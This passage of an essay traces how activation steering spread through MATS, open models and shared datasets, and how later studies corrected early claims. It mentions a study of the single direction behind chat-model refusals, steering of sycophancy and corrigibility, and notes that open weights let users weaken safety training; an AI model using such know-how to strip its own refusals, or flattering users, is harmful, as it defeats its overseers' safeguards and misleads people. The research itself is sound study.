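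She also had time to correct early mistakes. In July she tested layers 28 to 30 of the model's 32. In August she concentrated on layers 21 to 28 and noticed in a quick test of earlier layers that layer 15 also had an effect. In the paper's full sweep, layer 13 worked best. If each attempt had required days of training, she might have spent most of the summer on the wrong layers. The GPT-2-XL team also moved on quickly when something didn't work. The team spent an hour looking for a vector that made the model speak French, didn't find one, and reported the failure.

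Steering work is also easy to divide among several people, because each behavior needs its own questions and vector but the code stays the same. Schulz could build a dataset about made-up facts while Gabrieli worked on other behaviors, and neither had to wait for the other. If one vector had failed, the paper would still have covered the other six behaviors. By contrast, when a team trains one large model together, a mistake in one part can ruin the whole run.

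Steering code is also short, which helps inexperienced researchers. The summer program had no dedicated help with debugging or learning to use tools such as TransformerLens, though mentors sometimes provided it. One fellow reported going from "very rudimentary ML skills to reasonable researcher skills" over the summer. Someone at that level can write a hook but would struggle to set up training across many machines.

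An eight-week schedule gives researchers enough time to show that a steering vector works on one or two models, but little time to find out where it fails. Later studies found that steering vectors fail fairly often.

### Later papers and training courses

Program fellows kept working on steering after 2023. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, addresses the difficulty of predicting a vector's side effects. They steered a model and used a sparse autoencoder to measure which features became more or less active. They then used these measurements to build vectors that strengthen one chosen feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. Across a range of tasks, these vectors balanced steering strength and readable text better than those made with Panickssery and colleagues' method. MATS lists Sviatoslav Chalnev and Matthew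 Siu as fellows.

The 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues on the single direction behind a chat model's refusals also began in MATS, in the winter 2023–24 stream led by Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens. To choose his fellows, Nanda gave 30 people a month of online training that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He kept 10 of them, mainly based on their work in the sprint. The chosen pairs could continue their sprint projects in Berkeley, so they arrived with results.

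Anthropic runs a similar program, Anthropic Fellows. Its participants led a 2025 paper on "persona vectors" by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Their method automated much of the preparation by having a language model write the contrasting prompts and test questions from a user's description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Anthropic paid for the program, but the experiments used small open models from Alibaba and Meta that any university group could have downloaded.

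Training courses teach the skills a fellow needs before starting a mentorship program. The best known is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which lasts about a month in London and publishes its exercises for free. In one set, students rebuild the GPT-2-XL steering experiment with NNsight. Someone who has done this already knows how to write most of the code for a first steering project.

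### Would the papers have appeared without the programs?

MATS has published evidence that its fellows do well, but much less on what they would have done without the program. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programs, which include the maze and Llama 2 cohorts. Forty-six percent replied (72 people), and 78 percent of them were doing alignment research. People with good news may be more likely to reply. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the others were in the field, to about 90 percent, if all of them were. The survey was about careers, so it can't show whether a particular paper depended on the program.

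The fellows were also capable before they arrived. MATS accepted only 15 percent of applicants in the summer of 2023, and 23 percent of those in the research phase had a PhD or were studying for one. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they might have done that summer without MATS, half included independent research in their answers. In a smaller, optional survey, all 17 respondents thought they would have spent the time less usefully without the program. This is some evidence that the program helped, but the respondents were judging an experience they had just chosen and enjoyed.

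Activation steering would almost certainly exist without MATS. The fellows were working on Turner's ideas, since he thought of both the cheese vector and its use in language models. He could have pursued these ideas without the program, as he did with GPT-2-XL. Turner also names two other groups that independently arrived at nearly the same technique in 2023.

I would not extend that conclusion to the Llama 2 paper.

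Panickssery, not a mentor, had the idea of using a dataset of prompt pairs instead of a single pair. In the month Llama 2 came out, MATS placed her under Hubinger and provided a GPU to run the model on. It also placed Turner's two fellows in the same cohort, so the three could divide the behaviors among themselves. Someone else would probably have averaged over many pairs before long, but this arrangement contributed a good deal to the paper on seven behaviors and its public code.

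The programs also take up mentors' research time. In winter 2023–24, 74 percent of the mentors who answered a survey by Rocket and colleagues said mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. Some of the fellows' papers may therefore have replaced work the mentors would have done themselves.

Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would give a better answer, since the two groups should be about equally able. MATS now collects the mentors' rankings needed for such a study. Nanda's training month allows a smaller comparison of the same kind, between 10 people who continued and 20 who had the same preparation but did not continue.

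## How did the method pass between groups, and was anyone directing it?

Activation steering spread mostly through research code, sets of test questions and forum posts with runnable notebooks, all of which anyone could download. No organization decided who should work on it or what they should study. But nearly all the teams relied on models that a few companies had paid to train, and some of the earliest teams also relied on a small group of donors.

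### From GPT-2-XL to a national laboratory

The GPT-2-XL team published its results in a May 2023 post with two notebooks. One built the method from scratch. The other reproduced the post's sample texts and let readers try their own vectors on Google's Colab service. GPT-2-XL needed a paid Colab plan, but readers could run the smallest GPT-2 for free.

Some people who commented on the work later joined it. Julian Schulz gave feedback on the post, and the team quoted his explanation of why editing a model's activations might change which goal it pursues. He joined the Llama 2 project at MATS that summer.

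Panickssery's first post on Llama 2, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, also came with a notebook and files of results. By September 2024, eleven other research posts on the forum had linked to it. At least three were Panickssery's own, so the number overstates how many people took up the idea.

Panickssery could work quickly partly because Anthropic had already released a large collection of questions for measuring how models behave. In one, an invented 38-year-old PhD student at MIT says that private firms have too much influence over language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The answers are "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". Adding A to the end of the question gives a sycophantic text, and adding B gives its opposite. Each question with its two answers was already a contrast pair, so Panickssery didn't have to write any prompts to make the vector.

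The later paper by Panickssery and colleagues used Anthropic's questions for five of its seven behaviors. For the other two, hallucination and refusal, the team had GPT-4 write new questions. Anthropic's license for the questions requires little more than credit. The team released its own code under the MIT license, which is similarly permissive.

Panickssery and colleagues built on the GPT-2-XL team's method by averaging over many prompt pairs. They note that both Kenneth Li's group at Harvard and the Center for AI Safety with its partners had already used or tested the mean-difference formula. Their main change from the Center's work was to use pairs of texts that differ by a single token, so fewer unrelated differences end up in the vector.

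Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), at University College London and the nonprofit research group FAR AI, then tested this version more widely in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They chose the method because it was simple, effective and popular, and kept the formula, the multiple-choice format and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They tested 40 sets of questions instead of seven behaviors, and all but one set came from Anthropic's collection. They also added a second model, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion weights, and checked whether a vector still worked after they inserted new instructions into the prompt. All of this ran on one 40 GB graphics card.

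They searched the layers of Llama 2 and chose layer 13, as the original team had. But they also looked at individual questions, while the original team had looked at averages, and found that a vector could push some answers toward a trait and others away from it. They could check this without asking anyone for data or access because the original team had built everything from publicly available components.

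The refusal study by Andy Arditi and colleagues also began at MATS. Panickssery, one of its co-authors, carried the method over from an earlier project. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, took their procedure for averaging and subtracting activations from the refusal study. They work at Iowa State University, Northeastern University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

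Rahman and colleagues wanted to control which programming language or software library a model uses when the user doesn't specify one. They studied five pairs, such as Python and C++, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For four of the pairs, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that specified one option, 100 that specified the other and 100 that mentioned neither. They changed the formula slightly, averaging the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt instead of using one position.

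Without steering, the models nearly always chose common tools such as Python and NumPy. The vectors shifted all three models toward the chosen alternative, often even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. They worked less well for rarer libraries, and too large a coefficient made the code repetitive or incomplete. In 2023 the forum was interested in sycophancy and models' goals, which have little to do with the choice of programming tools.

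*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, traces the method to the GPT-2-XL team and to Panickssery and colleagues, and lists the work from the Center for AI Safety as related. Its abstract calls Panickssery's version "the standard mitigation" for sycophancy. The study tests vectors that other researchers had built for role-playing. Steering toward skeptical personas made two models less sycophantic and, unlike the standard method, did not make them less accurate when the user was right. By 2026, then, researchers were sharing finished vectors as well as the method, and trying them on problems the vectors weren't built for.

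### Separate routes to the same method

Citations can show which earlier work a team acknowledges, but not always how it learned about the method. Some groups copied code, some read papers and some may have come up with the idea themselves.

Copying is easiest to establish for repeng, which reused code from the Center for AI Safety and its partners. Vogel (2024), in *repeng*, asks academic users to cite that group's paper along with the library. Vogel's post on vgel.me mentions the GPT-2-XL work by Turner's team in only one sentence, so a programmer who learned steering from Vogel could easily have never heard of that team.

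The Harvard group probably developed a similar method independently. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) started from the finding that a simple classifier reading Llama's activations could distinguish true answers from false ones far more often than Llama gave true answers. The researchers trained one such classifier for each attention head and kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers.

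They then steered only those heads, adding ασθ to the output of each one. Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength. Otherwise, the method uses the same subtraction and addition that Turner's group used. On Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

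Alex Turner counts the Harvard work by Li and colleagues as independent of his group's work on GPT-2-XL. The Harvard paper cites the GPT-2-XL work, so Li's group knew about it by the time they finished the current public version, but they may still have come up with the idea on their own. They started from classifiers that detect truth, while Turner's group started from a maze-solving network, and the two methods change different parts of the model.

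Turner names in-context vectors, by Sheng Liu and colleagues, as a third independent case. Turner's explanation for the coincidence was "I guess something is in the water." Liu's group used vectors to make text less toxic and to change its style. They steered attention activations in every layer instead of the residual stream in one. Their paper came out about six months after the GPT-2-XL post, so they had more time to hear of the earlier work. The main evidence that they worked independently is Turner's statement, though Turner had little reason to give other groups more credit than they deserved.

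A more ordinary explanation is that the underlying ideas were already public. In 2016, the artist and researcher Tom White described using the mean-difference formula to make a "smile vector" for a model that generates faces. He averaged the model's internal vectors for smiling faces, subtracted the average for faces without a smile, and added the result to the vectors for other faces to make them smile. The GPT-2-XL team discussed White's work in its post, along with research from 2013 that used similar arithmetic on words. Several groups could therefore build on earlier work and arrive at steering separately in 2023.

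A team at the IT University of Copenhagen is harder to classify. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) use the same formula for contrast pairs but cite neither the GPT-2-XL work nor the Llama 2 paper. They build on the work from the Center for AI Safety and on in-context vectors. Turner describes the Center's work as a follow-on to the 2023 work, so the Copenhagen team may have received some of his group's ideas secondhand. They also call their vectors "control vectors", the term in Vogel's post. They don't cite the post, and could have picked up the term there or elsewhere.

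### How many groups took part?

The best count comes from a survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), with statistics on 87 papers published before the end of August 2024. Academics alone wrote 58 of them, or two thirds, while 19 were collaborations between academia and industry and only 8 came from industry alone. The remaining two are unexplained.

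These figures cover more than activation steering, because the survey includes methods that alter a model's weights and methods that use training to find a vector. There were therefore fewer than 87 papers on steering as defined here. But Wehner and colleagues may have missed some of the groups that worked separately. They looked for later work that cited the papers by Turner, by Li and by the Center for AI Safety and its partners, and they searched for terms such as "activation steering". A team that used another name and cited none of the three papers would have been hard to find.

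The count also doesn't measure how many independent groups there were, since one group can write several papers. The institutions mentioned so far give a better sense of how widely the method spread. They include universities in Boston, Copenhagen, Hangzhou, Hanoi, Houston, London and Singapore, as well as IBM, the UK government and Lawrence Livermore.

These groups used steering for different purposes. The Copenhagen team wanted to improve a model's reasoning, so they needed an opposite of good reasoning for contrast. They first asked models to give wrong answers, but a model that succeeds at this is arguably reasoning well. They then tried questions the model had got wrong, and strings of 75 random characters. Subtracting the activations for random text worked better than using no contrast, even though random text isn't a natural opposite of reasoning.

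In one example, the team asked Mistral-7B how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as much white. The model's answer was 2.5 without steering and the correct 3 with steering. A vector made from simple logic puzzles also improved the model's accuracy on school math problems. The team tested only two other models, both smaller, and their improvements were slight.

Newcomers also explained the method to each other. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a guide on the LessWrong forum, warns readers that it is based on about three weeks of study and that its author is not an expert. Readers had to judge such a guide's accuracy without an editor or reviewer, but they could learn the basics without waiting for a textbook or course.

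### Who paid?

Companies, governments and private donors all paid for parts of this work, and most of them were not paying for steering in particular.

| Resource or project | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Llama models | Meta |
| Gemma models and Gemma Scope | Google |
| Questions about model behavior | Anthropic |
| GPT-2-XL project | Long-Term Future Fund |
| MATS | Open Philanthropy and other donors |
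| NDIF, the shared service for large models | US National Science Foundation |
| Code study by Rahman and colleagues | US Department of Energy |

The largest expense was training the models. Meta used 184,320 GPU-hours for the initial training of the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, according to its paper. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $370,000, enough to make two million vectors at 17 cents each. The whole Llama 2 family took about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or $6.6 million. These figures exclude staff, failed runs and the human ratings that Meta used to turn the models into assistants.

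If each of the 87 papers in the survey had used as much computing as the unusually large language study by Michaelov and colleagues, the total would have been about 609,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what Meta used for one family of models. The steering teams needed little funding because others had already paid the largest expense, training the models.

Public money mattered most for running very large models. The National Science Foundation granted $9 million for NDIF, more than the estimated cost of the computing for Llama 2.

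Private donors paid for much of the early work at MATS and by Turner and his collaborators. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to people working on risks from AI and other threats to humanity, supported the GPT-2-XL project. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of MATS. It had also funded the Long-Term Future Fund, so the two were not fully independent. If both had stopped funding AI safety in 2022, several of the people described here might have worked on something else in 2023.

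But later teams had many other sources of money. Rahman and colleagues were funded through a contract and a research program at the Department of Energy. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), another survey, acknowledges AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run research program, and a scholarship at the University of Warwick. The Chinese company Yixin Group provided computing for the comparison by Ye and colleagues. By then, no single funder could have ended research on steering, and there is no sign that these funders agreed on a plan.

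### Was there central coordination?

Nobody divided the work among the teams. In 2023, at least three groups developed much the same technique under three different names. A coordinator could have spotted the overlap and asked two of them to test the first group's results or move on to another problem.

The survey by Wehner and colleagues found a similar imbalance a year later. Of the 87 papers, 60 mainly proposed better methods, 22 mainly applied existing ones to a problem, and only 3 focused on evaluating the methods. New methods are easier to publish, so each team had good reason to propose one, but nobody was responsible for making sure that enough people checked the results.

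It is harder to say whether anyone set the agenda, because a few people had a lot of influence over the early work. Turner led or mentored the maze project, the GPT-2-XL project and part of the Llama 2 project, and ended the post on Llama 2 by inviting readers to apply to work with him at MATS. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens and supervised the refusal study. Tan led the test of 40 question sets and was also an author of the survey by Wehner and colleagues. Many of these people read and posted on the same two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a popular post could influence what a newcomer tried next.

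These groups look more like an ordinary research community than a coordinated program. A mentor could choose fellows and suggest projects, but could not stop anyone else from working on steering or tell them how to do it. The Harvard group had its own approach, and the researchers in Copenhagen and at Lawrence Livermore chose problems nobody at MATS had assigned. They didn't need permission, because the models, code and questions were already public.

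The stronger argument against calling the field uncoordinated is that free resources can direct research without anyone intending it. Of the ten models that the papers in the survey used most often, eight were Llama models or derived from them, and nine had between 7 and 13 billion weights. Only one group, Anthropic, experimented on a proprietary frontier model, its own Claude. By choosing which sizes of Llama to release, Meta largely determined the sizes of model that the field would study.

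Anthropic's questions also influenced which behaviors researchers studied. Sycophancy is an important problem, but researchers could also download thousands of ready-made contrast pairs for it. The behaviors in the Llama 2 paper, and 39 of the 40 question sets in the test by Tan and colleagues, came largely from what Anthropic had chosen to measure in 2022. Studying a behavior that Anthropic had left out would have taken a team extra work, as hallucination and refusal did for Panickssery and colleagues.

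Neither Meta nor Anthropic was managing steering research. Meta gave no instructions to the people who downloaded Llama, and Anthropic released its questions before the GPT-2-XL post existed. Teams also moved to other models when they had a reason to. The Copenhagen group chose the Pythia family to compare models of several sizes. Rahman and colleagues used one model each from Google, Alibaba and Meta to check that their results didn't depend on a single family.

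NDIF comes closest to controlling the field's resources. It decides which large models to host, and during its pilot it selected who could use Llama 3.1 405B, so it can limit some experiments on very large models. But most steering teams run smaller models on their own graphics cards and don't need NDIF's approval.

The field had no central coordination, but it did depend on suppliers. Any number of teams can experiment on a downloaded model, and the company that trained it doesn't need to know what they are doing. A laboratory that runs a particle accelerator, by contrast, has to choose among physicists' proposals because only a limited number of experiments can use the machine.

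The suppliers' main power is that they can stop supplying. They can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a team working on Llama 2 could continue even if Meta never released another model. But if Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba all stopped, researchers would be left with aging models, and their findings would apply less and less to the systems people use. A donor could replace a lost stipend or GPU budget with a few thousand dollars, but few of the funders in the table could pay for a new generation of models.

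## Did scattered work produce reliable knowledge?

Nobody had the job of checking steering results, but by 2025 researchers had corrected most of the boldest early claims. Steering does change what a model writes, but the effect varies a lot from one input to the next, strong steering makes the text worse, and a well-written prompt works better than steering in most broad comparisons. Most of these problems come from the method itself, though scattered work made some of them harder to see.

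### A record that didn't last

The GPT-2-XL paper went through several versions. One online by October 2024 reported better results than any known method on two tasks, making text less toxic and continuing negative movie reviews in a positive tone. Turner and colleagues got a toxicity score 8 percent lower than that of the next best method, PREADD. But they took the rival scores from other papers, some of which used different models.

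The team withdrew the claim in a version of *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. This version compares all the methods on the same Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion weights, and adds a second test based on text from /pol/, a message board known for offensive posts.

| Method | Toxicity, standard prompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Perplexity, /pol/ |
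|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 (−20%) | 0.305 (−6%) | 48.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 (−19%) | 0.269 (−17%) | 20.5 |
| PREADD | 0.099 (−22%) | 0.234 (−28%) | 19.3 |
| Language model arithmetic with a classifier | 0.090 (−29%) | 0.205 (−37%) | 18.7 |

On /pol/, all five rival methods the team tested reduced toxicity more than steering did. Steering also made the text much less natural, more than doubling its perplexity, while no rival's perplexity exceeded 22.8. The sentiment results were more mixed. Steering turned positive reviews negative 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for a prompt and 47.1 percent for the best method. The steered reviews were again the least fluent.

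The team explains that stronger methods had come out in the meantime and that its standardized tests showed no consistent advantage for steering. The newer methods can't fully explain the change in results, because both comparisons included PREADD. PREADD did worse than steering when the team used published scores, but better on both toxicity tests when the team ran every method on the same model. The model and the sample of prompts had also changed, so we can't attribute the reversal to the published scores alone.

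The abstract of the October version claimed control "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". The later abstract adds the word "sometimes", but a sentence in that version's discussion still describes steering as changing behavior without damaging general performance.

### What the averages hid

The early Llama 2 results were averages over many questions. Tan and colleagues pointed out in July 2024 that previous papers had not studied how much the effect of steering varied between inputs, and that those papers' claims may therefore have been too optimistic.

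They measured this with the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the unwanted answer from that of the wanted one. They repeated this with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-}) \approx s\,c + b$$

Here c is the coefficient, b is the value without steering, and the slope s is the "steerability". The vector works as intended if s is positive, but adding it makes the wanted answer less likely if s is negative.

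Suppose a vector has a slope of 2 on six of ten questions and −1 on the other four. The average slope is 0.8, which looks like a moderate success, although the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on 40 percent of the questions.

Tan and colleagues found this kind of reversal for every behavior they tested. On several of their 40 sets of questions, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half the inputs, though they don't report an overall rate. Corrigibility was among the more dependable behaviors, with most questions clustered around a high positive slope. Questions about myopic reward split into two groups that responded differently, which may help explain why the original Llama 2 paper found almost no average effect for that behavior.

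Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although the researchers had balanced their data so that the wanted answer was A as often as B, the corrigibility vector worked better when it was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Balancing could not fix this because the model was easier to push toward one letter. Gao and colleagues ran into a similar problem with answer letters two years later.

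The results for new prompts were more encouraging. Behaviors that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually still easy to steer after the researchers added new instructions. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the behaviors kept exactly the same order from easiest to hardest to steer, was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors carried over less well when the new instructions changed the model's normal behavior. This is a serious limitation, because people often steer a model to get behavior it doesn't normally show.

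Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. This master's thesis from the University of Tübingen uses 36 sets of questions and the same Llama 2 model. Braun measured how closely the activation difference d_i from each contrast pair points in the same direction as the steering vector v:

$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\|d_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

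The value is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Steering worked more reliably for behaviors with higher values. When the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviors. A team can calculate these values from activations it has already saved, before it steers anything.

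### Is steering better than a prompt?

In the 2024 post on Llama 2, Alex Turner wrote that a sycophancy vector outperformed both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, which means showing the model a few example answers. Readers disputed this in the comments on the forum copy, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*. One reader noticed that on the 13-billion-weight model, sycophantic examples raised sycophancy more than the vector did. Examples meant to reduce sycophancy appeared to increase it, which suggested that the prompts were poor.

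One of the researchers agreed that the criticism was fair. Nobody had optimized the prompts, and every experiment had used a system prompt that told the model to be honest. The test also couldn't show whether steering or fine-tuning reduced sycophancy more, because both had nearly eliminated sycophantic replies.

#### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on a much larger scale. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and intervened at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept they prepared 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

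AxBench tests methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must detect whether a passage contains a given concept, and in steering, it must make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

A language model then judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points: the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

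$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question gets zero. An answer that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two gets 1.5 overall. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions, and reported the score on five others.

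The table shows steering scores averaged over the two layers of each model. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
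| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with training data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| LAT (principal component of differences) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
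| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Prompting scored highest on average, followed by the three methods that Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning. Their own ReFT-r1 scored highest among the steering methods, but it requires gradient descent. The mean-difference method that most small teams had learned scored about a third as high as prompting on the smaller model and less than a quarter as high on the larger one.

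The same mean-difference vectors were among the best at detecting concepts, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily work well for making the model write about it. The linear probe is an even clearer example, scoring 0.94 for detection and about 0.1 for steering.

The larger model made prompting much more effective but did not improve the mean-difference vectors. When a model follows instructions better, prompting becomes a stronger baseline for steering to beat.

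#### Gemini and "I was wrong!"

The same thing happened at Google DeepMind, where Turner tested steering on Gemini models. Turner and Mark Kurzeja published an account of the project in 2025. Mean-difference vectors had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested they didn't work on Gemini 1.5. The team switched to BiDPO, a method that trains the vector by gradient descent to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

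On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a steering vector trained on 256 questions initially raised Gemini's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4. After Google updated the model, the vector still raised accuracy by 17.6 points, to 92.6 percent, but the examples in the prompt now raised it to 95 percent, and LoRA fine-tuning did at least as well. The new version of Gemini was much better at learning from examples, so the vector no longer had an advantage, and the project ended.

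Turner called the result largely negative and credited another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose skepticism had proved more accurate. A commenter under the announcement, evidently Turner, described the pain of losing a bet and admitted having been wrong to be excited about this line of research.

This probably explains why Turner later added the line "I was wrong!" to the 2024 post on Llama 2. The line appears below a passage expressing the hope and expectation that steering would work as well on frontier models. Turner gives no reason in the note, but the Gemini project tested exactly this prediction. The note doesn't withdraw the Llama 2 measurements.

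#### Newer methods, and a wider test

Later methods have closed part of the gap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate how a successful prompt changes a model's activations. They report that their best versions compare favorably with prompting on AxBench.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods, including this one, on the same two Gemma 2 models. It measured many more kinds of side effects than AxBench had, including changes in math, general knowledge, truthfulness, social bias and refusals. No steering method got more of the target concept into the text than prompting did without also causing more side effects. The 2026 method by Heyman and Vandeputte raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 out of 2, but made the other measures worse by an average of about 12 percent of their range.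 Whether it beats prompting therefore depends on how much a user cares about the side effects.

Yang and colleagues also found that methods without training, such as mean difference, generally had a worse balance than trained ones. But the mean-difference method achieved a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, which is an advantage for small teams.

Some researchers still get better results from steering. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues reduced social bias more with steering vectors than with prompting. The vectors improved scores by 12.8 percent on the dataset used to tune them, but by only 1 percent on another.

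The type of target may explain part of the disagreement. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested broad goals, such as an enthusiastic tone, and narrow ones, such as using the word "hooray". On Gemma 2 9B, prompting and the mean-difference method both averaged about 3.0 out of 4 on the broadest goals, but on the narrowest, prompting scored 3.1 and the mean-difference method 0.1. The early projects mostly steered broad things such as mood, topic and sycophancy, which suit the mean-difference method. Many AxBench concepts are narrower, because labels for autoencoder features often describe particular words.

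### Which faults come from scattered work?

When one team tests many methods under the same rules, most of the confusion caused by scattered work should disappear, but faults in the methods themselves should remain.

The field's terminology is confusing. Tan and colleagues call the mean-difference method contrastive activation addition, following the Llama 2 paper. Wu and colleagues call it DiffMean and credit other researchers, who had studied how models represent true and false statements. Braun notes that the field has two names, activation engineering and representation engineering. Heyman and Vandeputte show that at least four methods with different names steer with the same formula, adding a fixed vector multiplied by a coefficient.

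How researchers classify a method can even change which approach appears to win. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT, which trains a small change to a model's activations, as fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues count it as steering. Steering lost clearly on AxBench when LoReFT was excluded, but with LoReFT included, the best steering method tied with prompting on the small model and still lost on the larger one.

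Scores are just as hard to compare. On Gemma 2 9B, the mean-difference method got 12 percent of the maximum score in AxBench and 50 percent in the test by Xu and colleagues. Both tests use a harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency scores, but they have different targets and training examples. The GPT-2-XL paper reports toxicity scores, while Tan and colleagues measured slopes, and there is no way to convert any of these measures into another.

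Teams using the same formula can still get different results if they take activations from different texts or tokens. Ye and colleagues varied only these two choices. Average success ranged from 0.20, when they averaged over answers that already showed the target behavior, to 0.48, when they used the last token of a prompt asking for it. AxBench's training examples contain the concept in the answer but no instruction to mention it, so its setup resembles the weaker one. This may partly explain why the mean-difference method scored low on AxBench.

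Hand-picked examples made early results look more reliable than they were. The GPT-2-XL team disclosed that the model's reply about wanting to be "with you forever" was the best of thirty samples. A shared test would have given readers a better idea of the typical result. But centrally organized research can also produce misleadingly good results. The Gemini team at first thought its vector had raised accuracy on a test for made-up answers from 25 to 56 percent, then discovered that somebody had reversed the correct answers in the data.

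Three groups duplicated effort in 2023 by working on much the same technique, but because they got it to work on different models, readers could be more confident that the basic effect was not one team's mistake. Researchers have since repeated work on evaluations too. Yang and colleagues list five earlier steering benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, each covering only some of the relevant questions.

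The remaining faults appear even under a common test. Tan and colleagues used one protocol for all 40 sets of questions and still found vectors that backfired. On AxBench, every steering method produced less relevant answers as its strength increased. Heyman and Vandeputte offer one possible reason, which is that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while an ordinary steering vector changes them by the same amount at every token. A coordinating body might have found these problems sooner, but better organization could not have fixed them.

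### Who found the faults, and how long did it take?

The inexpensive tools behind the early claims also let outsiders check them, which is the best reply to the charge that the work was unreliable. Tan and colleagues needed one graphics card, a downloaded model and public questions. Braun was a master's student using a university's computers. Wu and colleagues used Google's free Gemma models and autoencoders, along with pyvene, an open library that Wu had helped write. Open Philanthropy, which had also supported MATS, provided part of their funding, so the same donor helped pay for both the early work and its correction.

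| Early claim | Date | Correction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors shift several Llama 2 behaviors on average | December 2023 | Effects vary widely and often reverse (Tan and colleagues) | July 2024 |
| A sycophancy vector beats few-shot prompting and fine-tuning | 2024 | Both prompting and fine-tuning beat steering on a broader test (Wu and colleagues) | January 2025 |
| Steering gives the best results on toxicity and sentiment | Online by October 2024 | The same team withdraws the claim | Version for ICLR 2025 |
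| Steering should work as well on frontier models | 2024 | Steering loses its advantage on Gemini | 2025 |

The corrections took between several months and about a year, fairly quick for research. Not all of them contradict the original claims. Tan and colleagues showed what the Llama 2 averages left out but didn't show that the averages were wrong, and AxBench didn't test sycophancy.

Researchers have also checked steering methods more often since the survey by Wehner and colleagues found few papers focused on evaluation. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering experiments, lists six papers from 2024 to 2026 that examine whether steering is reliable or how to evaluate it. But corrections don't necessarily change which methods people use. In 2026, *Playing Devil's Advocate* still called the Llama 2 method the standard remedy for sycophancy.

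The same open access that allows outsiders to check a model also allows users to weaken its safety training.

Outsiders couldn't have made the Gemini correction, because the model is closed. They could see a similar trend in AxBench, where prompting improved with model size and the mean-difference method didn't. But those results come from two sizes of Gemma 2, so they are weak evidence about much stronger models.

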